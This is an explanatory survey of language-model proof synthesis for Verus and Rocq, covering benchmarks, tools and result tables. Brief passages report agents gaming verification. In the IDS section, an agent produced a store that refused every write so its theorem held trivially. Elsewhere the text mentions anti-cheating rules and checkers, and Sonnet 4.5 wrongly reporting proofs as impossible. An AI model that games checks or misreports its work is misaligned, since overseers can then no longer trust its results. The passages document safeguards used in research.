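Yang and colleagues built their own benchmark, Verus-Bench, because none existed for Verus. Each of its 150 tasks gives the code and the specification but leaves out the proof. 78 tasks come from MBPP, a collection of beginners' programming problems, and 38 from Diffy, a set of array programs for testing verifiers. Another 23 come mostly from Verus tutorials, and 11 from CloverBench, a set of textbook algorithms. With its proof included, an average task has 52 lines, of which 8 are specification and 11 are proof, including 7 lines of loop invariants.

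As a baseline, the team sampled GPT-4o repeatedly without refinement or repair. This proved 67 tasks (45 percent) in up to 125 attempts each, so AutoVerus's other 70 successes came from the way it organises the work. AutoVerus needed less than 30 seconds or three model calls for more than half of the tasks. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tool spent 4 cents per task, 4.25 times less than the best earlier one, which puts AutoVerus at about 17 cents. Newer models still benefit from repair on these programs. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 proves 72 percent of Verus-Bench without a debugging phase.

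The 91 percent depended on the version of Verus. In *KVerus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran AutoVerus with Claude Sonnet 4, counting a task as proved if any of three runs succeeded. It proved 129 tasks with the March 2025 release of Verus and 87 with the August 2025 release. The later release required a `decreases` clause on loops, which AutoVerus's fixed examples lacked. Yang, Sun and colleagues argue more broadly that hand-written repair rules often fail on new kinds of errors as well as on new versions.

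### RagVerus: searching the repository

Every Verus-Bench task fits in one file, but in a real Rust system, as in seL4, much of the proof context is in other files in the repository.

*RAGVerus* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a search step before AutoVerus's phases. It indexes every function in two forms, the code and a model-written summary in plain language. It converts both into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are similar. For each task it retrieves up to three similar functions with their finished proofs, plus the signatures of functions and types that the proof might need. The search excludes the target's own proof.

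The search worked well on small programs. With five attempts per task, GPT-4o proved 25 of 139 Verus-Bench programs on its own and 84 when given similar code as examples. Some of this gain probably comes from near-duplicates, since the pool of examples included the rest of Verus-Bench. Zhong and Si mention two Diffy programs with the same sequence of loops, although one needs reasoning about remainders and the other about sums.

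The first version of RagVerus was tested on 383 functions of systems code from VeriSMo, a security module for confidential virtual machines. Zhong and Si later extended the benchmark to 755 tasks from four projects and named it RVBench, adding IronKV, a distributed key-value store; Vest, a library for reading and writing binary formats; and Anvil, a framework for controllers that manage computing clusters. They call a task *complex* if its human-written proof calls other proof functions, and *simple* otherwise. The table shows how many tasks AutoVerus's pipeline proved with and without the search.

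| Project | Simple tasks | Without search | With search | Complex tasks | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo | 52 | 7 | 23 | 331 | 52 | 52 |
| IronKV | 12 | 4 | 4 | 117 | 17 | 23 |
| Vest | 16 | 5 | 6 | 198 | 20 | 33 |
| Anvil | 2 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 11 |
| All | 82 | 17 | 34 | 673 | 94 | 119 |

Overall, the success rate rose from 15 to 20 percent. On VeriSMo alone it rose from 15.4 to 19.6 percent, and the entire net gain was on simple tasks. Proofs for these tasks often fail because they break the project's own conventions. For example, VeriSMo has its own integer type for proofs, and without examples GPT-4o would write a logically sound argument with the wrong type. Including a few proofs from the same project in the prompt fixes this problem.

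Complex tasks need more than correct style. Some human proofs use more lemmas than RagVerus retrieves at a time, some run to over 80 lines, and functions that look alike may need quite different lemmas. An IronKV experiment by Zhong and Si suggests that finding the right lemmas is not enough. When they replaced the dependency search with the signatures of exactly those functions the human proof uses, the system proved 22 of 129 tasks, compared with 27 for the ordinary search and 21 for no search at all. Similarly, many of GPT-4's seL4 proofs still failed after it was given the facts they should cite. However, chance could account for much of the IronKV result, because the differences are only five or six tasks and the model's output is randomly sampled.

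Outside VeriSMo, the search did help with complex tasks, raising the number proved from 42 to 67 of 342. The difference may be due to the pool of examples. In the first paper, the search covered only VeriSMo's own code, and the second paper reports identical figures for VeriSMo. On IronKV, restricting the search to the project's own code cut the successes from 27 to 16, fewer than with no search.

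Each task also got only two drafts and at most two repairs, so the 20 percent figure measures what GPT-4o could do within four calls.

### KVerus: following references instead of resemblance

KVerus, from Liu and colleagues, uses dependencies to find relevant code, because two functions can look alike without either being useful in the other's proof. It builds a graph of the repository that links each item to any others that may be needed to check it, follows these links up to three steps from the target function, and adds what it finds to the prompt. A proof may also need lemmas that the target function doesn't reference. To find them, KVerus has a model write a one-sentence description of each lemma from its formal statement, then searches the descriptions for facts the proof seems to require. When repairing an error, it also looks up matching passages in the current Verus documentation,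 which is why its performance barely dropped when Verus changed.

With Claude Sonnet 4 and up to ten repair rounds, KVerus proved 183 of 359 tasks (51 percent) from three repositories. The same model with error messages but no search proved 16. This is a weak baseline because it could not look at other files, which an ordinary coding agent can do.

Removing one kind of help at a time showed that KVerus relied on different kinds in different projects. In CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Asterinas operating-system kernel, KVerus proved 52 of 166 tasks, but only 10 without the graph and 7 without the lemma search. In a memory allocator, removing either made no real difference, but removing the Verus documentation cut the successes from 50 to 2.

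KVerus also wrote proofs for 23 previously unverified CortenMM functions, and the kernel's developers accepted them. In one group of 15 proofs, it completed 10, and the other five were impossible because the specifications were faulty.

### VeriStruct: whole data structures

AutoVerus and RagVerus start from a finished specification and prove one function at a time. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a data-structure module, in which several functions share the same data, and a set of unit tests. The model has to write the specifications as well as the proofs.

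A module needs a *view* and a *type invariant*, which a single function often does not. A view is a function that maps the data in memory to a mathematical object, so that specifications can ignore how the data is stored. A type invariant is a property that every instance of a type must have and every operation must preserve.

A ring buffer, for example, stores a queue in a fixed array and wraps around at the end. With four slots, head = 3 and tail = 1, the queue consists of slot 3 followed by slot 0. A good view returns those two elements as a sequence, along with the capacity, so that adding an element to the buffer means appending to the sequence. The model sometimes proposed a view that returned the whole array and both positions. This was legal but useless, because every specification would have to repeat the wrap-around arithmetic. VeriStruct therefore prompts the model to revise its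 first view to make it more abstract.

VeriStruct first calls the model as a *planner* to decide which of four modules a given data structure needs. The modules write the view, the type invariant, the specifications and the proof annotations, in that order. Each module produces three samples, and VeriStruct keeps the one that lets Verus verify the most functions. It then runs a repair loop like AutoVerus's for up to five rounds. In a typical error, the model specified for the ring buffer that `enqueue` succeeds if `is_full()` is false. Verus rejected this because specifications may not call executable code, and the repair was to write a specification version of `is_full`.

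A model that writes its own specifications could write trivial ones, and the unit tests are there to prevent this. Verus tries to prove the assertions in the tests rather than running the tests. When a test calls `enqueue`, Verus can use only the `ensures` clause of `enqueue` to reason about the result. If the clause is too weak to prove the assertion, VeriStruct prompts the model to strengthen it. A specification can still omit anything the tests don't check.

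Sun and colleagues evaluated VeriStruct on 11 modules, including a bitmap, a tree-based map and a read-write lock. The modules had 129 functions, including test functions. Using OpenAI's o1, VeriStruct fully verified 10 modules and 128 functions, and failed only on one function of a binary search tree's node type. No module took more than 13 model calls or about 12 minutes.

| Method | Modules fully verified (of 11) | Functions verified (of 129) |
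|---|---|---|
| o1, everything in one prompt, up to 13 rounds | 4 | 52 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 102 |
| VeriStruct with o1 | 10 | 128 |

Claude Code is a general coding agent that could run Verus freely, and it used a newer model and slightly more tokens. VeriStruct's structure evidently helped on these modules. But VeriStruct's 99 percent is not comparable with AutoVerus's 91 percent, because AutoVerus worked from a fixed specification and could not make the task easier by weakening it.

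### Why small programs were a poor guide

For *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) took 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems and compared them with those in Verus-Bench. The table gives averages per task.

| | Verus-Bench | Systems tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in total | 52 | 954 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Of these, loop invariants | 7 | 1 |
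| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |

The systems tasks are longer and require different skills. The proofs in Verus-Bench are mostly loop invariants, and much of AutoVerus's advice is about writing them. Systems code has few loops. Proving it correct requires reading hundreds of lines of definitions and splitting an argument into lemmas, which Verus-Bench hardly tests.

RagVerus's low success rate could have been due to its four-call budget or to GPT-4o, but AutoVerus did no better with the newer o4-mini. It proved 20 percent of the 849 tasks, even though each file already contained every definition the proofs needed. So for the models of that period, a high score on Verus-Bench was weak evidence that a tool could prove systems code. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved 94 percent of the same tasks with an ordinary coding agent.

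## File systems and distributed systems proved in Rocq, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have verified several file systems and distributed systems in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A Rocq proof, like an Isabelle proof, is usually a script of tactics. Rocq is also a programming language, so developers can write a system in it, prove the system correct and have Rocq translate it into OCaml or Haskell to run. (Others have used Verus for such systems, including the key-value store IronKV and the storage projects covered by Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*.)

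In 2025 two groups tested language models on theorems from existing Rocq projects. In 2026 a third group had agents write distributed key-value stores and their proofs from scratch.

### Crashes and lost messages

Ordinary Hoare triples aren't enough for a file system, because the power can fail between any two disk writes. A function interrupted this way never finishes, so its postcondition doesn't apply. Creating a file, for example, means writing two disk blocks, one to mark the file's record as in use and the other to add the file's name to a directory. A crash between them can leave a record that no directory points to.

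Many file systems avoid this with a *write-ahead log*. Suppose block A must change from a₀ to a₁ and block B from b₀ to b₁.

1. Write a₁ and b₁ to the log.
2. Write a commit record, which marks the log as complete.
3. Copy a₁ to A.
4. Copy b₁ to B.
5. Erase the commit record.

After a crash, a recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it copies both values from the log and then erases the record. Otherwise it ignores the log. A crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves a₁ and b₀ on the disk, but the commit record is there, so recovery produces a₁ and b₁. A crash between steps 1 and 2 leaves the old values in place. If recovery itself crashes, it can run again, because copying the same values twice gives the same result.

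Proving this requires a condition that holds after every single write. Here it has two cases:

- There is no commit record, and A and B hold both old values or both new ones.
- There is a commit record, the log holds a₁ and b₁, and each block holds either its old or its new value.

The proof shows that every step, including the steps of recovery, preserves the condition, and that recovery from any state that satisfies it ends with both old values or both new ones. Disks make this harder because they can reorder writes. If the commit record reaches the disk before the log entries do, recovery may copy garbage into A and B. The code therefore has to wait for step 1 to reach the disk before it starts step 2, or the proof fails.

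FSCQ, developed at MIT, was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. Its proof uses Crash Hoare Logic, which extends Hoare triples with a recovery procedure and a crash condition like the one above. The xv6 kernel proof of 2026 also covers crash recovery.

Distributed systems are hard to verify because messages can arrive late, out of order or never. A client may write to one replica (a copy of the data) and then read from another that hasn't received the update yet. An invariant has to describe all the replicas and all the messages in transit, and the proof has to show that every possible event preserves it.

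### Half the human proofs as hints

In *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2025) used FSCQ's theorems as a benchmark. They tested four general models without extra training: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt contained the definitions and theorem statements from the current file and the files it imports. If the prompt was too long, they cut the earliest parts. In a second setting, the prompt also included the human proofs of a randomly chosen half of FSCQ's theorems, and the models had to prove theorems from the other half.

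Selene had models write a whole proof at once. Qin and colleagues instead built each proof one tactic at a time with *best-first search*. At each step, the search picked the open goal with the highest score, which was the sum of the log-probabilities the model had assigned to the tactics leading to it. It then got up to eight next tactics from the model and ran them in Rocq. It discarded any that Rocq rejected, that took more than five seconds or that led to a state it had already reached. It gave up after 128 queries, or earlier if no goals were left to expand.

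GPT-4o did best, proving 38 percent of the theorems it was tested on when given the human proofs as hints. To save money, the team tested the larger models on only about 5 percent of FSCQ's theorems. GPT-4o proved 57 percent of the theorems whose human proofs were shorter than 64 tokens, which made up about 60 percent of the total. These figures imply that it proved only about a tenth of those with longer proofs. No model proved a theorem whose human proof was longer than 512 tokens.

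The success rate also varied across the system. With hints, the search proved more than half of the lemmas about Crash Hoare Logic, although this logic was created for FSCQ. It did better than the team expected on general-purpose helper lemmas and worse on lemmas about the file system's own components, probably because those depend on more theorems and on custom tactics.

Most failed searches ended because no goals were left to expand, and few reached the limit of 128 queries. Raising that limit alone would therefore have helped little, although allowing more than eight suggestions per goal might have helped. Too much context was part of the problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with a million tokens of context than with 128,000, and when the team wrote prompts by hand with only the essential definitions, models proved some very short theorems they had previously failed to prove.

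FSCQ's proofs were public, but the models don't seem to have copied them. The average similarity between the generated proofs and the human ones was less than 0.6, where 1 means identical. Random pairs of FSCQ proofs scored 0.36, but two proofs of the same theorem should be more alike than a random pair even without copying.

### Neighbouring proofs and named lemmas

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of proof context. *In-file context* is everything above the theorem in its file, including finished proofs. *External dependencies* are the definitions and theorem statements from the project's other files that the human proof relies on. Supplying these dependencies reveals part of the answer, as in Selene's dependency test.

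The team used 187 theorems from hs-to-coq, a tool that translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and 579 from Verdi, a framework for building verified distributed systems. The hs-to-coq theorems concern basic Haskell types and functions, while those from Verdi concern systems whose network may reorder or drop messages. Five models each had one attempt per theorem, with no feedback from Rocq. The table gives success rates in percent for the two models that did best with full context.

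| Context supplied | hs-to-coq, GPT-4o | hs-to-coq, o4-mini | Verdi, GPT-4o | Verdi, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 49.2 | 51.9 | 30.6 | 29.7 |
| External dependencies only | 39.0 | 43.3 | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| In-file context only | 44.4 | 43.3 | 29.4 | 30.6 |
| Neither | 25.7 | 27.8 | 6.6 | 7.8 |

In Verdi, the external dependencies added almost nothing once the models had the in-file context. Without the in-file context, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower, even though the team then added to the dependency list any statements from the same file that the human proof used. The models had lost the surrounding proofs and the lemmas that the human proof didn't use. RagVerus had a similar result on VeriSMo, where a few finished proofs from the same project helped with the project's conventions.

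Success rates fell as the human proofs got longer, though models occasionally proved theorems whose human proofs had more than 20 tactics. Proof length explains some of the gap between the projects, since 56 percent of the human proofs in hs-to-coq have at most four tactics, compared with 23 percent in Verdi. Bayazıt and colleagues also report that in-file context helped less with longer proofs in hs-to-coq, and sometimes hurt, whereas in Verdi it helped at every length. The hs-to-coq part of this finding is weak because only about 13 of the project's theorems have human proofs of 15 to 19 tactics, so a 7.7-point drop in that group is one theorem.

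Some of the longer proofs generated for Verdi were identical to the originals, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. In hs-to-coq, only short proofs matched, and those could have matched by chance.

Other proofs were better than the originals. One Verdi theorem states that a node that was never initialised cannot have failed. The human proof uses induction and has 29 tactics. o4-mini's proof has four, because it uses the logically equivalent theorem just above in the file, which states that every failed node was initialised. CoqHammer, a conventional proof-search tool similar to Isabelle's Sledgehammer, also finds this shortcut.

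The oddest failures were *stuttering* proofs, in which a model repeated one tactic seemingly without end. GPT-4o mini did this on a lemma about list equality that takes a human three tactics. Its first tactic was wrong, and after a few more steps it kept repeating the same `rewrite` command. A search like the one used for FSCQ would have dropped this proof at its first line. Stuttering was uncommon, but it happened with several models and in both projects. The team suspects that the low sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable next word, is the cause, but didn't test this.

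### Writing the code and the proof together

In all of these tests, people had already written the code, the theorem and the supporting lemmas. The models only had to fill in one missing proof at a time, each of which was known to exist. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a specification. The agents had to write a distributed key-value store and prove that it refines the specification, using the same kind of forward simulation as the seL4 team.

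The method, IDS for short, relies on Rocq's `Admitted` command, which accepts a lemma without a proof, like Isabelle's `sorry`. An agent starts with a mostly empty program and extends the code and the proof together. At each step it may define part of the program, prove an open lemma, or split a lemma into smaller ones that it leaves open. Rocq then checks the whole file. If it reports an error, the agent tries another tactic or returns to an earlier version.

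In a small example from the paper, the agent writes a function that should return true exactly when every number in a list is below n. For a list that begins with x, the agent splits both the code and the proof into the cases x < n and x ≥ n. For x ≥ n, it first tries code that skips x and checks the rest of the list. This makes the lemma for that case false, since with n = 3 the function would return true for [5]. The proof fails, so the agent changes the code to return false, and the proof succeeds.

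Rocq accepts an `Admitted` lemma even if it is false, so a draft that passes the check may still depend on a lemma that can't be proved. Agents can therefore spend a long time on a design that won't work, so IDS monitors their progress. If an agent is stuck, a separate model call suggests helper lemmas. If it stays stuck, another call uses the record of failed designs to propose a new design, and a fresh agent starts on it.

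The team tried IDS on seven specifications. One came from Chapar, a verification project published in 2016, and the team wrote the other six with an expert. Each describes what clients may observe:

- *Read-your-writes*: a client's reads reflect its own earlier writes.
- *Monotonic writes*: every replica applies a client's writes in the order the client issued them.
- *Monotonic reads*: a client never sees an older state than one it has already seen.
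- *Causal consistency*: a client that sees an update has also seen everything the update depends on, so nobody sees a reply before the message it answers.

A fifth specification combines the first two properties, and a sixth, *labelled* causal consistency, requires causal order only for topics a client subscribes to. Chapar's specification is a second version of causal consistency.

The baselines were two ordinary coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the same prompt and budget. IDS mainly used Codex as its underlying agent, so its advantage came from how it organised the work. The table shows successful runs out of three, with IDS's median time and cost.

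| Specification | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | Hours | Cost | Lines of code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | $52 | 622 |
| Monotonic writes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $58 | 722 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | $93 | 958 |
| Monotonic reads | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | $102 | 1,063 |
| Causal consistency (Chapar) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | $148 | 3,037 |
| Causal consistency (new) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | $155 | 3,807 |
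| Labelled causal consistency | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | $136 | 3,924 |

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a proof like Chapar's takes 9 to 12 months of expert effort. GPT-5.4 may have been trained on Chapar's published proof, but that can't be the main reason IDS succeeded, because Codex used the same model and failed all three times.

IDS completed the Chapar proof by changing how the program stored its data. The first design stored each replica's data as one large object, as the specification does. The hardest lemma states that when a replica delivers a message, it has already seen every update that the message depends on. With the first design, IDS had to prove this for all replicas and all messages in transit at once, and it got stuck. It then switched to a separate entry for each key, which records who wrote the value and what it depends on. This allowed it to split the lemma into smaller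 ones about single messages, entries and clocks. IDS succeeded in 20 of 21 runs, but in only 4 of 21 when the team made it settle on an implementation before starting the proof.

The main difference from proving existing code is that IDS can redesign the system when a lemma is hard to prove. An engineer verifying a database already in use can't redesign its storage this way, so IDS's results provide little evidence of how hard that proof would be. But IDS also has to invent the invariants and lemmas that the FSCQ and Verdi tests supplied, as many as 128 lemmas for one store.

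Letting the agent choose the code also makes it easier to cheat. Refinement requires only that the specification allow everything the program does, and a program that does nothing useful can satisfy that. In one run without safeguards, an agent produced a store that refused every write, and its correctness theorem was trivially true. IDS therefore runs a script that rejects leftover `Admitted` lemmas, added axioms and four known patterns of empty solution, though a new kind of empty solution could still get past it.

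Detailed error messages mattered even more than the joint design. When the team replaced Rocq's messages with just "accepted" or "rejected", only 1 of 21 runs succeeded. The effect was much larger than the one Selene found for GPT-4, perhaps because an IDS agent makes many repairs in a run, while GPT-4 could retry only once.

The team also tested whether an agent could write correct stores without proving anything. For each of four properties, Codex wrote 100 implementations and picked the best. When Codex had the formal specifications, IDS could prove only its read-your-writes store correct. The stores for monotonic reads and causal consistency violated the specification in a simple test. The store for monotonic writes passed the test, but IDS could not complete its proof, so the code may be wrong or just hard to verify.

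IDS also measures each design's performance and searches for faster ones, so the proved stores run at a reasonable speed. On five cloud machines, its Chapar store handled up to three times as many operations per second as one of Chapar's hand-written versions. But none of the seven specifications covers fault recovery or adding and removing machines, both of which a production store needs.

IDS's proving agent also works on existing code. It proved 97 of the 100 hardest tasks in CoqStoq, the benchmark published with Rango, while Rango proved 28, Codex 46 and Claude Code 51. Without IDS, Codex and Claude Code each proved 148 of the 150 programs in Verus-Bench, so that benchmark is now too easy for comparing good systems.

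## VeruSAGE and agents on eight verified Rust systems, December 2025

The 849 tasks on which AutoVerus scored 20 percent come from a study that Yang and colleagues published in December 2025. They wanted to know whether earlier tools had done badly on systems code because of their design or their models. They tested four models (o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on the tasks, each with two kinds of agent. Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 81 percent of the tasks with an ordinary coding agent. But each task required only one missing proof, in a system whose code and specification people had already written.

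### The eight systems

All eight systems are open-source Rust projects that use Verus. The largest, Anvil, concerns Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on a cluster of machines. A Kubernetes *controller* repeatedly compares the state of the cluster with the state its operator wants and acts to remove the difference. Yang and colleagues took tasks from one of Anvil's controllers and from two lemma libraries that its controllers share, and report the two groups separately. The last column of the table gives the rounded average length of a task file.

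| System | What it does | What its proofs establish | Tasks | Lines per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, libraries | Lemmas for reasoning about what eventually happens | General facts that the controller proofs use | 104 | 80 |
| Anvil, controller | Keeps a set number of copies of a program running | The cluster eventually reaches the desired state and stays there | 63 | 4,000 |
| IronKV | Key-value store spread over several machines | Each machine follows the protocol and keeps a correct record of which machine stores which keys | 118 | 400 |
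| Memory Allocator | Rust version of mimalloc, which hands out memory to programs | Each block it hands out is valid and not in use elsewhere | 89 | 80 |
| Node Replication | Keeps several copies of a data structure for use by many threads | The copies behave like a single data structure | 29 | 100 |
| NRKernel | Page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory | Each operation changes the intended mapping and no other | 204 | 1,200 |
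| Atmosphere | Microkernel | System calls do what an abstract specification describes | 157 | 1,300 |
| Storage | Stores data in persistent memory | Data stays consistent after a crash, and the code detects corruption | 63 | 540 |
| Vest | Reads and writes binary formats | Reading back what was written gives the original data | 22 | 100 |

Most tasks are small pieces of these results, and the main theorems depend on many more lemmas. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) traced one Anvil theorem to 655 supporting lemmas. The theorem states that four controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually reach a stable state.

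On the advice of Verus experts, the team left out proofs that use a few complex features, mainly for concurrent code. This affected only the Memory Allocator and Node Replication, but Node Replication is a concurrency library, so the omission removed much of what makes it hard to verify. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) later built a benchmark from such proofs, more than half of them from these two systems. Many of the tasks require ghost code that connects an atomic operation, which other threads cannot interrupt, to an abstract protocol for sharing data. Four coding agents running GPT-5.6 Luna filled 75 to 85 percent of single gaps when given 20 minutes for each. They restored only 29 to 47 percent of modules from which all the selected proofs had been removed.

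### Cutting a task out of its project

Each task starts from one function, which may be a lemma or ordinary Rust code. The team prepared the task as follows.

1. They checked that the function needs a written proof and dropped it if Verus could verify it without one. Verus has improved so much that many proofs people wrote two or three years earlier are now unnecessary.
2. They ran Verus in a mode that logs everything it uses to check the function. From the log they built a single file with the relevant data types and specification functions, and the signatures of the functions and lemmas that the target calls.
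3. They replaced the bodies of those other functions with a placeholder that tells Verus to trust them. To check the target, it needs only their `requires` and `ensures` clauses.
4. They deleted the proof from the target by hand, leaving its code and specification as they were.

The model therefore sees no finished proof from the project. This makes copying harder, but it also removes the neighbouring proofs that had helped models in RagVerus and in the Verdi experiments. For the 460 tasks whose human proof calls helper lemmas, however, the file includes the statements of exactly those lemmas, which reveals part of the answer, as in the dependency tests on seL4 and Rocq.

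A few trials in complete repositories suggest that extracting tasks into single files makes them easier. Sonnet 4.5 proved three IronKV tasks in the complete repository, at 2.2 times the usual cost. It also proved one of two Atmosphere tasks that it had solved from single files. On the other, `add_mapping_4k`, it ran for an hour and used more than $40 of tokens before it hit a usage limit.

### Two agent designs

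In the *hands-off* design, a general coding agent gets a short prompt, mostly rules against cheating. The agent can run Verus and a program that checks for cheating, and read the source of Verus's standard library. It chooses its own strategy and decides when to stop. The team used GitHub's Copilot agent for GPT-5 and the two Sonnets, and OpenAI's Codex for o4-mini.

The *hands-on* design is called VeruSAGE. The team built it by adding about 15,600 lines of Python to AutoVerus, after interviewing the authors of the Memory Allocator and Storage about how they write proofs. VeruSAGE works in steps, and each step has the same parts:

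- Verus checks the current proof and reports its errors.
- A selector keeps this version or returns to an earlier one.
- A planner, which is a call to the model, reads the errors and a log of past attempts and picks an action. There are 16 actions for failed assertions alone, such as splitting into cases, using induction or calling a solver for bit operations. VeruSAGE removes any that cannot apply, such as using a lemma when the file has none.
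- Another call to the model carries out the action as a small edit to the file.

The selector needed new rules because progress on a hard proof can temporarily increase the number of errors. For example, if one assertion fails, the model might split it into three cases and prove only one. Verus then reports two errors instead of one, and AutoVerus would have rejected the new version. VeruSAGE accepts it if the original error is gone and no errors have appeared outside the split. After a call to an arithmetic solver, which should prove its goal outright, VeruSAGE still requires the number of errors to fall. VeruSAGE stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

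The table gives success rates over all 849 tasks, with average time and cost per task. Yang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, in a later revision.

| Model | Hands-off success | Time and cost | Hands-on success | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 3.3 min, $0.81 | 41% | 12.8 min, $0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | about $0.70 | 45% | not reported |
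| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.7 min, $1.30 | 56% | 12.7 min, $0.52 |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% | 9.2 min, $6.65 | 58% | 7.1 min, $1.72 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7.2 min, $5.61 | 67% | 6.9 min, $1.47 |
| Opus 4.5 | 94% | 15.3 min, $13.65 | not tested | – |

The team tried the four original models with both designs before matching models to designs, and was surprised that VeruSAGE made the Sonnets worse. VeruSAGE addresses two problems that the weaker models had. The first was syntax errors. With the hands-off agent, 38 percent of o4-mini's final proofs and 16 percent of GPT-5's contained them, compared with about 1 percent for the Sonnets. VeruSAGE includes a Verus tutorial and a syntax-repair step. The second problem was that the weaker models stopped early. On the Anvil controller, o4-mini ran Verus fewer than three times per task on average, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it almost 14 times. VeruSAGE makes every model continue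 until it succeeds or reaches the limit.

Sonnet 4.5 didn't need this help, and working on one error at a time slowed it down. In the Memory Allocator task `segment_start_mult_commit_size`, it found a correct proof after ten VeruSAGE steps, but it had already passed the 20-minute limit. Without VeruSAGE, it began by adding 53 lines to the 52-line file and finished on its third try, in two and a half minutes. Still, Sonnet 4.5 costs less with VeruSAGE, at about $2.20 per proved task compared with $6.90 without it.

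Better agent design can still greatly improve a weak model's results. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves an agent by analysing its past runs. Applied to VeruSAGE, it raised o4-mini to 58.5 percent, about the same as hands-off Sonnet 4.

### Which systems stayed hard

The next table gives success rates by system, using each model's better design. The times and costs are averages per task.

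| System | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Time and cost | Opus 4.5 | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, libraries | 48% | 79% | 86% | 100% | 3.1 min, $1.86 | 100% | 1.3 min, $1.86 |
| Anvil, controller | 19% | 32% | 24% | 37% | 12.5 min, $12.31 | 83% | 22.8 min, $32.87 |
| IronKV | 35% | 44% | 69% | 84% | 6.7 min, $4.56 | 96% | 7.6 min, $9.78 |
| Memory Allocator | 62% | 72% | 75% | 90% | 5.2 min, $3.81 | 94% | 3.4 min, $5.53 |
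| Node Replication | 72% | 83% | 86% | 100% | 2.0 min, $0.85 | 100% | 1.3 min, $2.21 |
| NRKernel | 30% | 48% | 55% | 74% | 8.9 min, $6.35 | 91% | 32.0 min, $22.30 |
| Atmosphere | 37% | 45% | 62% | 83% | 8.3 min, $7.15 | 93% | 18.4 min, $15.60 |
| Storage | 49% | 62% | 70% | 78% | 7.4 min, $5.84 | 97% | 5.3 min, $9.12 |
| Vest | 68% | 73% | 82% | 100% | 2.4 min, $1.50 | 100% | 1.4 min, $1.88 |

Every model's success rate fell as task files got longer. The Anvil controller's files are by far the longest, with about 2,000 lines of specification per task.

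Its proofs also depend on *inductive invariants*, which Sonnet 4.5 often failed to find. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and each step adds 2. The counter never equals 7, but induction cannot prove this directly, because a counter at 5 satisfies the claim and then reaches 7 on the next step. The proof needs the stronger claim that the counter is always even, which rules out 7 and remains true after every step. For a controller, the stronger claim may have to describe every component of the cluster and every message between them. Yang and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that finding such invariants still seemed beyond Sonnet. Opus 4.5 then raised the success rate on the controller from 37 to 83 percent.

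In Storage, many failures involved a macro that generates functions describing how data is laid out in memory. Sonnet 4.5 could read the macro's definition but apparently could not work out what code it would generate.

When the team reran Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks it had failed in Anvil's controller, Storage and NRKernel, it solved about 10 percent of them, so chance played only a small part in the results.

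### A success and a failure

In one successful proof, Sonnet 4.5 proved an Atmosphere lemma about sequences. Let s be a non-empty sequence whose first element is not v. Part of the lemma is that s without its first element contains v exactly when s does. Sonnet 4.5 first cited a standard library lemma about skipping elements, then proved both directions. If v is in the shortened sequence, it is in s at position 1 or later. If v is in s at position i, then i cannot be 0, because the first element is not v, so v is still there after the first element is removed.

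The argument is correct, but Verus needed only the citation. The other 16 lines of the 17-line proof are redundant because Z3 finds those steps by itself. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote such proofs, perhaps because it could not predict which steps Z3 would find. In the 688 tasks it solved, it added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for people. A script can shorten these proofs by deleting lines and rerunning Verus, but generating the long versions still costs money.

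A typical failure in NRKernel comes from how its developers hide definitions. The project is large, so they declare some specification functions *closed*, which means that other modules can see their names but not their bodies. They supply lemmas that state what other modules may rely on. The following example is invented but has the same structure.

```
closed spec fn well_formed(e: Entry) -> bool { ... }

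proof fn lemma_addr_bound(e: Entry)
    requires well_formed(e),
    ensures e.addr < 0x1000,
{ ... }
```

Suppose a proof in another module must show that `e.addr + 1` cannot overflow when `well_formed(e)` holds. Calling `lemma_addr_bound(e)` is enough. In many NRKernel tasks, Sonnet 4.5 kept looking for the hidden function body instead of using such lemmas, then reported that the proof was impossible without it. Yang and colleagues note that people also find this kind of abstraction hard.

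### Proofs that people had not finished

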